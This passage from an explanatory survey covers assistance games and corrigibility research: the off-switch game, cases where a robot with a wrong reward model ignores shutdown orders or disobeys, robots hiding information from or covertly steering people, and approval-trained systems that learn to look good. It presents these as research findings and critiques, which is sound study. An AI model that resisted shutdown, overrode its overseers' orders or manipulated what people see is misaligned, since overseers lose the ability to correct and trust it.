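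Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 participants. Each person built the same house five times, first as practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the experienced human player.

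People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its responses to corrections impressed them. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. This response, which nobody had programmed, follows from treating the human's action as evidence about the goal.

The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak baseline. It had first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions in 10,000 games, but it had only nine recorded games of a human expert helping. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, and the best version still built only about 3 per cent of the house with a simulated partner. The shortage of recordings may explain this poor result as much as the use of imitation does.

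The study did not include a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, in which people judge a system's outputs. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a judge would find it hard to say whether one step left was better than one step up. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive the people giving feedback, but this argument remains theoretical without that comparison.

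The study also did not involve a physical robot. In the simulated world, both players see every block exactly, and either can undo a mistake by breaking a block. People also work from a blueprint that specifies their goal precisely. A cook who has only a rough idea of what to make for dinner would be harder to help, and a robot could not undo a mistake such as chopping the wrong vegetable.

### Simulated people in newer work

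*MindZero* (2026) uses a smaller construction game to study when an assistant should commit to a guess. A human wants to put together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to infer which ones while the human is moving. It has to come up with possible goals itself instead of choosing from a list. Waiting too long leaves the helper little to help with, but committing too early may lead it to work towards the wrong goal and lose time switching to another.

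Other researchers are applying the approach to conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues had already sketched a version for language models, in which each message is an action and a written description of the user's task serves as θ. One model plays the user, and another, which can read the description, judges whether the assistant completed the task. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant gains by finding bugs the user would have missed.

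*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants on simulated conversations of up to five exchanges and, like Shah and colleagues, treats the user as part of the environment. It identifies the simulated user as a source of problems when the assistant later works with real people, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a small language model against different simulated users and scores its answers on 1,024 separate tasks, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Comparing these scores can show which simulated user produced the better assistant, even when no real person takes part in the training.

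## Whether uncertainty makes a robot accept correction

People need to be able to stop a robot that is making a mistake. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a robot corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

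Supporters of CIRL argue that a robot unsure of the goal has a reason to let people stop it. It tries to maximise the human's reward, so if a person who knows that reward reaches for the off switch, the robot was probably about to do something bad. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument as a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering one action and does not know how much the action is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the human's reward.

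Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge's decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the judge allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good. If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting and acting have equal value.

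The theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth and always chooses accordingly, that waiting costs nothing, that the game lasts one round, and that the robot can't learn about the reward in any other way. The result holds only if the human's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

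People also make mistakes. A human who errs with probability ε stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when ε = 0.4, which is also the robot's own probability of being wrong. The two probabilities match because the possible gain and loss are equal. In that case, a robot that leans towards acting defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. If it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, it would not defer to anyone who erred more than 1 per cent of the time.

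The robot defers more readily when a bad outcome would be worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows any belief about the action and separate error rates for good and bad actions. By this formula, if a bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good defers to anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. The kind of error matters too. In the original example, waiting is still worth 3 if a nervous human stops every bad action and half the good ones.

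Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

variance of the belief × average sensitivity of the human's choice to the value − size of the expected value × probability that the human overrules the robot

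The second product is what the robot would lose if someone pressed the off switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and whether the toddler pressed the switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

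A designer might try to get the robot to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### More rounds and costly questions

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the theorem's assumptions one at a time. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey, but here it has 99 rounds left and might find something better, so it stays on and proposes the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human still says "switch off",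 the robot can infer that none of its other actions would be better than switching off.

That repair depends on the human choosing correctly between "wait" and "switch off", which is harder when the robot proposes long plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask constantly. In the example above, if the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5 before counting the interruption. If the interruption reduces that value by more than 3, the robot should act without asking. Freedman and Gleave doubt that this is always a defect, since a robot that asks permission to pick up each mug would be nearly useless. A robot that acts when it is fairly sure, and stops when someone tells it to, may be closer to what people want.

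### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. The human knows θ but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and does what is best under that estimate. If a cook has asked for less salt in nineteen similar soups and asks for more in the twentieth, this robot may treat the last order as a mistake, whereas an obedient robot adds the salt.

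They prove that a robot that does this optimally earns, on average, at least as much as an obedient one in every round, and that it obeys every order only if the human never errs. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that really are best. The proof assumes that the robot starts with the right prior and human model, θ stays fixed, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and no step affects the next.

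A robot can disobey orders it should follow if its features leave out something that matters to the person. For example, if they cover taste and speed but not allergies, an order to leave out the nuts seems to make the meal worse for no reason, so the robot treats it as a mistake and adds the nuts anyway. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did as well as possible. An extra feature gives the robot one more way to make sense of an order, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

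They also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that ignores the prior and picks the θ under which the human's orders are most probable. Such a robot follows the first order it receives if any θ in its set would make that order the best choice. It can therefore obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have followed it if that order had come first. If it would have refused many of them, its features probably can't explain what the human wants, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not hinder the others. Another advantage of ignoring the prior is that the robot chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how often the human errs.

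### When the robot's reward model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes robots that choose between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds, the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, the programmers mistakenly wrote a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot does not know about the error. It therefore expects the risky path to be worth either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever θ is. Although this robot is uncertain about θ and learns from the human's orders, no order can change its decision.

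Faulty robots lose 50 points when θ = 1. This happens in 5 per cent of all cases, so it lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is enough to make the average negative even if everything else goes perfectly.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path. A faulty robot ignores the order to stop, because switching off is worth 0 and continuing seems to be worth at least 2. The robot allows for occasional human mistakes, so it can explain the order as one. Every value of θ it considers makes the risky path good, so it is like the certain robot in the off-switch game.

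If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can always order the safe path and switch off any robot that takes the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if a robot can bypass the part of the path where the switch works, a faulty one will, and the losses return.

Rewarding the robot for switching itself off does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even robots without the fault will switch themselves off, which makes them useless. If the reward equals what the robot expects to gain by continuing, the robot has no strong reason to avoid the switch, but a trivial gain is enough to make it do so. Carey suggests, for example, that the robot might find another use for the switch's parts.

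The check for missing features would not catch every such fault. Suppose a robot's software records "stop" and "continue" as the same action. The robot would predict all of the human's first ten orders correctly, pass the check, and then continue whenever someone told it to stop.

### What defenders reply

In the discussion of his article with Freedman, Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that CIRL's inventors never believed it would remain corrigible under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem. But an off switch is mainly useful when something else has gone wrong, so one that works only when the rest of the system is correct has a serious weakness.

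Another reply is to give the robot a wider range of possible rewards and human models, so that the truth is more likely to be among them. Milli and colleagues give similar advice about features. Carey answers that a robot cannot reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, which can contain errors of their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have pressed a further objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. This is harmless if it learns the right thing. But the robot might be sure that a cook wants pasta, and unsure only about the sauce, when the cook has decided to eat out and reaches for the switch. The robot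 values guessing the sauce at 5 and letting the cook take over at 8, so it would stop if those were its only options. If it can also ask about the sauce and then carry on cooking, which it values at 10, its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask rather than to stop.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell argued that writing a procedure for learning what people want is real progress, just as it is easier to write an algorithm for square roots than to guess the root of a huge number. He also argued that the robot would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is easier than writing them down, but said that this does not help people switch the robot off if the procedure leads it to the wrong values. His objection concerns robots whose priors exclude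 the truth, where Russell's position is weaker.

Some researchers have therefore tried to make deference independent of what the robot learns. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that people could verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the robot five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. A mistake about the task should then not outweigh an order to stop, although the higher objectives still have to be right.

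Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions that such a robot would have to meet. It must shut down when asked. It must keep the human vigilant, meaning that the human asks it to stop whenever, as far as they can tell, continuing would be worse than shutting down. And shutting it down must do no harm on average, because otherwise the robot could make itself indispensable. They prove that a robot meeting all three conditions does not leave the human worse off on average, even if it is wrong about what the human wants. The proof covers how the robot behaves, not how to build one.

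### When human and robot see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants a robot to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the robot knows which version its code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

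| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human must decide without knowing which code the robot has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0. The pair then averages (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. They do better if the robot runs the older code immediately and waits only when it has the newer code. The human still allows the newer code only on version 2.0, which avoids the crash worth −5, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human, with a robot that shares their reward, can be better off if the robot sometimes acts without waiting for their approval.

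Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always wait without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing relevant that the robot doesn't, the robot never needs to wait. In other cases, giving the human more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33.

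A robot that can send the human only a few messages may also defer less than one that can send none, but a robot that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer. These results assume a rational human, a shared reward, free feedback, a single round and rules that both players know.

A robot with private information may also have a reason to limit what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, gives the example of a human choosing from a list of ten versions of a software package. Only the robot knows which versions are compatible with the human's other software, and it has no way to tell the human. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. The paper calls this interference because the robot could have shown the full list with the same effect on the world. However, a human who knows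 the robot's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the human and robot can do equally well without this kind of interference if the robot has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows. The second condition assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that the human understands the messages. Real explanations take time and can confuse people, so a robot that can talk could still have an incentive to interfere.

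The robot can also interfere to learn what a person prefers. Suppose it wants to know whether someone prefers computers built for graphics or for general processing, but both machines on offer are built for general processing. If the person picks the better machine, the robot learns nothing about this preference from the choice. It could find out by making one of the machines look like a graphics machine. It doesn't need to do this if it and the person can freely tell each other what they know.

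A third reason is human error, which can apply even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 points, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person averages about 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the right setting is worth only 1, the person errs much more often with the manual than with the summary, so a robot that trusts the model shows the summary. If the model is wrong, the robot withholds information for no benefit.

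Deference therefore depends on the robot having a good model of how people choose and a prior that includes what they actually want. A robot can be uncertain and still lack both, and observing people for longer may not supply them, because of the limits on inferring rewards from behaviour. Carey's faulty robot and the literal robot in the block-building game were both uncertain, yet nothing the human did could change the outcome.

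## Learning from comparisons, corrections and words

Someone who presses a robot's off switch also gives the robot evidence about what they want. Suppose a robot is hurrying across the kitchen with a tray of glasses. If the cook likes speed, finishing the run is worth 1 point more than stopping. If the cook is worried about breakages, finishing is worth 2 points less. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a cook who likes speed a 27 per cent chance of pressing the switch and a worried cook an 88 per cent chance. If the robot started with even odds and the cook presses the switch, the robot should now be 77 per cent sure that the cook is worried and should carry the next tray more slowly.

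In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out that the same calculation works for many other signals. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options and match each option to some robot behaviour, a step they call grounding. They model the human with the Boltzmann formula from the cupboard example, replacing the value of an action with the reward of the matching behaviour.

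| Signal | What the person chooses from | Matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The behaviours themselves |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent by the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
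| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

If an option fits several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. For example, a robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still or by crossing at the bridge. A person who wanted it to stand still could have said "stay there", so the pragmatic robot's reasoning, applied to words, suggests that the person wants it to cross. Suppose the behaviour the person wants has a reward of 1 and any other behaviour has a reward of 0. "Do not go into the water" then averages 0.5 whichever of the two behaviours the person wants, while "stay there" gets 1 if the person wants the robot to stay and 0 if the person wants it to cross. With β = 5 and only these two sentences to choose from, a robot that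 started with even odds should be 92 per cent sure that the person wants it to use the bridge.

The robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each depends only on θ and not on the others. Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating the person's choice of signal as evidence. If someone switches the robot off when they could have nudged it, the whole plan was probably bad. But the robot usually has to guess which options the person had. If the cook's hands were full and only the switch was within reach, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion.

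### Asking people to compare

Comparisons avoid most of this guesswork, because the robot presents the options itself. It shows two behaviours, A and B, and the person picks one. With β = 1, the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(person picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

A person picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 1 point, and 95 per cent of the time when it is better by 3 points. People can compare options even when they could not demonstrate the task, for instance because the robot's arm has too many joints to steer.

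Each answer reveals little, so the robot should choose its questions well. A popular method, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most values of θ. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show that this can produce questions that are hard to answer. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely, it may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the range only if the person could tell the two apart. They also prove that asking the person to compare a behaviour with itself gets the best possible score under this method, although the answer reveals nothing. The method works in practice only because the search usually finds a different question.

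Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own expected uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movement. It can ask them to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, or between 2 and 8. The robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer to either question, and the information it gains is that 1 bit minus the person's uncertainty about their answer. With 4.9 and 5.1, the person is almost as uncertain as the robot, so the gain is close to zero. With 2 and 8, if the person picks the speed nearer their preference 95 per cent of the time, their uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the gain is 0.71 bits.

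The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. After one answer in this example, another question would gain only 0.17 bits, so the robot should stop if the designer values the person's time at 0.2 bits per question. In tests that included a real robot, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and in simulations the robot learned faster from them.

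Comparisons are a slow way to start learning. If both behaviours reach the same goal, for example, the robot can't learn from the person's choice whether the goal matters. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were best at first, with comparisons better later for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons to refine what the robot has learned.

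### Why approval can mislead a robot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the logistic formula on a larger scale. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a neural network that gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that earns high scores. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, this is learning from comparisons, and θ is the network's weights.

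The formula assumes that people choose according to the full reward of each behaviour, including its later effects, but a person judging a single output has to guess those effects. Suppose a judge compares two recordings of a robot putting away pans. In one, the robot clears the counter quickly by cramming the pans into the nearest cupboard. In the other, it sorts them, which takes longer. Cramming looks 1 point better, so the judge picks it 73 per cent of the time. But if the cook then spends the week hunting for pans, cramming may be 3 points worse overall, and a judge who knew this would pick it only 5 per cent of the time.

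Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because the judges' mistakes are systematic, so more data would only make the robot more confident in the wrong reward. Training would then favour counters that look clear, much as Osei's cleaning robot learned to hide dirt under a rug. The problem is worse for robots than for a program that answers isolated questions, since many of a robot's actions matter only for what they make possible later, as single steps do in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game.

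Designers could ask people to judge longer recordings, or to wait until they have lived with the results. Either would make each judgement slower and make it harder to tell which of the robot's actions led to the result. Jeon and colleagues discuss another possibility, in which the person points out the best part of a recording. That would help identify which actions mattered, but would not account for consequences that come after the recording ends.

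### Learning from a push

A person standing next to a robot can also correct it by hand. Most robot arms designed for contact give way when someone pushes them and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot works as follows:

1. It plans the best path for its current estimate of θ.
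2. When someone pushes the arm, it bends the planned path smoothly in that direction, keeping both ends fixed. It takes the bent path to be roughly what the person wants.
3. It compares the feature totals of the two paths and updates its weights: new weights = old weights + α × (totals for the bent path − totals for the planned path).
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The number α sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee and gives no weight to being near the table or the person. Someone pushes the cup down, which raises the total for closeness to the table by 4. They also accidentally pull it slightly towards themselves, which raises the total for closeness to the person by 1. With α = 0.1, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.1, so the accidental pull has taught the robot to approach the person.

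Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most, which gives 0.4 and 0. If the person did want both changes, they can make the second with another push. In tests with a simulated person whose pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup closer, the robot needed corrections during an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule and 5.24 without it.

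In the human model, which is again Boltzmann-rational, people choose pushes that improve the path but prefer not to push hard. Losey and colleagues describe CIRL as the most general way to pose the problem, but they simplify it because an arm has to respond while someone is pushing it. The robot keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a full belief, and plans as if it will know θ at the next step. It therefore never acts just to learn more about θ.

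The researchers tested the method with ten people and an arm with seven joints. In three separate tasks, the arm carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop, and people pushed the arm to correct it. In all three, they spent less effort and less time on corrections when the arm learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original path. The researchers had shown them the path to teach, so the study tests how well a push conveys a known preference, not whether people have such clear preferences of their own.

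The method also treats each push separately. Someone guiding a robot arm around a vase may lift the arm first and then move it sideways, and the lift alone looks like a request for more height. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by interpreting connected corrections together.

### When the true goal is not on the list

People can also push a robot to correct something that none of its features describes. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance to the table, and someone twists its wrist to keep a cup upright. The twist will also move the cup up or down a little, and the robot will wrongly learn from that movement that the person wants the cup closer to the table or farther from it.

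In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) deal with this by making the robot infer β as well as θ. If no value of θ makes the person's behaviour look sensible, a low β explains it best. Suppose a cook can step towards the pasta, the rice or the door, and the robot considers only pasta and rice as goals. Under each goal, a step towards it is worth 1 and any other step 0. At β = 5, a step towards the door has a probability of less than 1 per cent under either goal. At β = 0, the probability is one third, about 50 times higher. The robot should therefore conclude that it does not understand the cook, and learn little from the cook's steps about whether the goal is pasta or rice.

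For physical corrections, the robot compares the actual push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If someone pushes with 10 units of force, the difference is 19 when 9 units would have been enough and 96 when 2 would have been enough, so the estimate is about a fifth as large in the second case. The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability that its features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

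Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did. In the other two, the methods did about equally well. People also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method. They did not feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better, which makes sense because detecting that a feature is missing does not teach the robot that feature.

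The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. In an earlier test, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, for which the robot did have a feature, and from such a path it inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations can reveal the mistake, but a richer set of features makes it easier to find a wrong explanation for any single demonstration.

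A robot can learn less from a person and still defer to them. In the off-switch game, a low β means the robot treats the human as unreliable, which gives it a reason to ignore them. Milli and colleagues instead had their robot keep obeying when it could not explain the person's behavior well. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm gives way to a push whether or not it learns from the push, so the person keeps some control. A robot without that safeguard should probably ask for help when it cannot explain what someone is doing.

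### Combining words with actions

A robot can also deal with an incomplete list by adding to it. Ghose and colleagues do this in BALI, the system behind the Italian dinner scene. A language model suggests goals that fit what the person has said and done so far, and scores how well each one fits. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the plausible goals and the person's stated preferences.

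BALI asks a question when

uncertainty about the goal > cost of interrupting × log(number of plausible goals)

Four equally likely dishes give the highest possible uncertainty, so the robot asks whenever the penalty for asking is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, it asks only when the penalty is below about 0.42. The penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which stops the robot from asking constantly. The robot chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

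The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. Each simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one of 30 recipes, which the robot did not know in advance:

| Method | Extra steps per meal | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language model alone | 11.4 | 45.4% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| Dialogue only | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
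| BALI, smaller model | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI, larger model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

Without questions, BALI identified the right dish hardly more often than the dialogue-only method, but it wasted far fewer steps. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, and it could choose actions that suited several of those guesses. With about two questions per meal, it also picked the right dish much more often.

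Without a list of the recipes, the version with the smaller model still wasted 4.1 steps. It wasted 1.6 when given the 30 recipes, and none when also given many ways to prepare each one.

These simulated cooks never made mistakes. A language model had also suggested their stated preferences, which may have made them easier for BALI's own language models to interpret. The evidence from a physical robot consists of three trials with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They described each action aloud, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step. The robot started blending fruit too early in one trial and poured oil into a salad bowl at the wrong time in another.

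### When people change their minds

BALI's tests assumed the person's goal stays the same. If a cook gives up on a smoothie and starts a parfait, a robot that only accumulates evidence will keep treating the smoothie as the more likely goal for a while. But if the robot discarded all its earlier evidence, it would lose useful information, because both recipes use yogurt and fruit.

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each consistent with a single known recipe. It adds each new action to every subset. If no subset fits any recipe any more, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for past actions that would fit a new recipe, discarding the most specialised ones first.

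The researchers simulated all 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another, both with people who followed their recipes perfectly and with people who made a mistake one time in ten. After a switch, the robot settled on the new goal sooner than an earlier method that relied on recent actions. Without a switch, the two methods settled on the goal at about the same point. In one trial with a physical robot, a researcher switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait, and the robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The older method did not detect it until the last step.

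Much like the robot in Bobu and colleagues' work, this robot checks whether any goal on its list explains the person's behavior. When none does, Bobu's robot treats the list as possibly incomplete, while this one assumes that the list is complete and the person has switched goals. If a cook improvised a dish that is not on the list, this robot would conclude that the cook kept changing their mind.

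### Getting people to reveal their goals

A robot can also act so that the person's next action reveals more about their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) looks for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things. For example, someone making a salad and someone making a stew both start by collecting vegetables, but the salad maker then puts the kale in a bowl, while the stew maker puts it in a pan. The robot can help collect the ingredients and leave the person to place the kale.

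The robot favours actions that many recipes share, such as fetching water or a spoon. These are likely to be useful even if its guess about the recipe is wrong, and once they are done, the person is left mostly with actions that reveal the recipe. In simulations with 30 recipes and an average of 18.7 necessary steps, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible needed 7.02, and one that updated its belief without steering the person needed 11.0. These results depend partly on the simulation's rules, because neither partner could wait or repeat an action, whereas a real cook could pause.

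The researchers then used the same idea against an opponent in hide-and-seek. The robot knows several routes the hider might be following, but not which one. It shows itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point, then moves out of sight so that the hider returns to the planned route and reveals which one it is. In trials with physical robots, it caught a hider controlled by a researcher in an average of 27 time steps, 39 fewer than searching at random and 24 fewer than just chasing the hider.

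There is a good case for calling this help in the kitchen, because fetching a spoon is useful whatever the cook is making, and the cook can still choose any dish. Ghose and colleagues also point out that people cannot always talk to a robot, for example because they have a disability or are already in a conversation. A considerate human helper might do the shared work first for the same reason.

In the hide-and-seek game, the method works on someone who is trying to keep a secret, so it does not need the person's agreement. A cook who is asked a question can decline to answer or say "I haven't decided yet", but if a robot steers the cook towards a revealing step, the cook may not realise that the robot is trying to find something out. If the cook has not made up their mind, taking that step may even create the preference that the robot then records.

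Steering is easier to defend if the robot tells people it is steering them, lets them wait, and takes only actions that would be useful anyway. The kitchen robot nearly meets the last condition, but the seeker is not designed to. The human partners in these experiments were all either simulated or researchers, so the results cannot show whether ordinary cooks would notice the steering, object to it, or make a different dinner because of it.

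## Active inference: goals as expected observations

An active inference agent has a model that predicts it will observe the outcomes it should bring about, and it acts to make them happen, rather than looking for behaviour that earns reward. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the view of the brain behind this with a broken escalator. People who step onto it prepare their bodies for movement, because their internal model predicts movement, and adapt once they notice that the stairs are still. An agent can remove such a mismatch between prediction and observation by correcting its beliefs (perception) or by changing the world (action).

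Active inference comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of how living things resist disorder. An organism survives only if its temperature, for example, stays within a certain range, so it has to avoid observations that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. Friston measures this improbability as −ln P(observation) and calls it surprise, whether or not the agent feels surprised.

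### The generative model

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, set out the version of the theory for step-by-step decisions, in which the generative model is a kind of POMDP. Suppose a robot looking for pasta finds an unlabelled box that holds either pasta or rice. Its model has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Likelihood: how probable each observation is in each hidden state | Shaking the box makes a loud rattle 80% of the time if it holds pasta and 20% if it holds rice |
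| B | Transitions: how each action changes the hidden state | Opening the box does not change what is in it |
| C | Prior preferences: how probable each observation should be | The camera shows pasta with probability 0.9 and rice with probability 0.1 |
| D | Initial beliefs about the hidden state | Pasta and rice are equally likely |

The robot uses A, B and D to predict what will happen, and C only to score those predictions. A preference of 0.9 for pasta therefore does not mean that the robot predicts a 90% chance of seeing pasta.

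### Perception

The robot shakes the box and hears a loud rattle. Bayes' rule says it should now be 80 per cent sure that the box holds pasta. That is easy to work out for two possible contents, but Bayes' rule adds up over every possible hidden state, which is rarely feasible in realistic problems. An active inference agent therefore starts with a rough belief and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

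F = divergence of the new belief from the old one + misfit between the new belief and the observation

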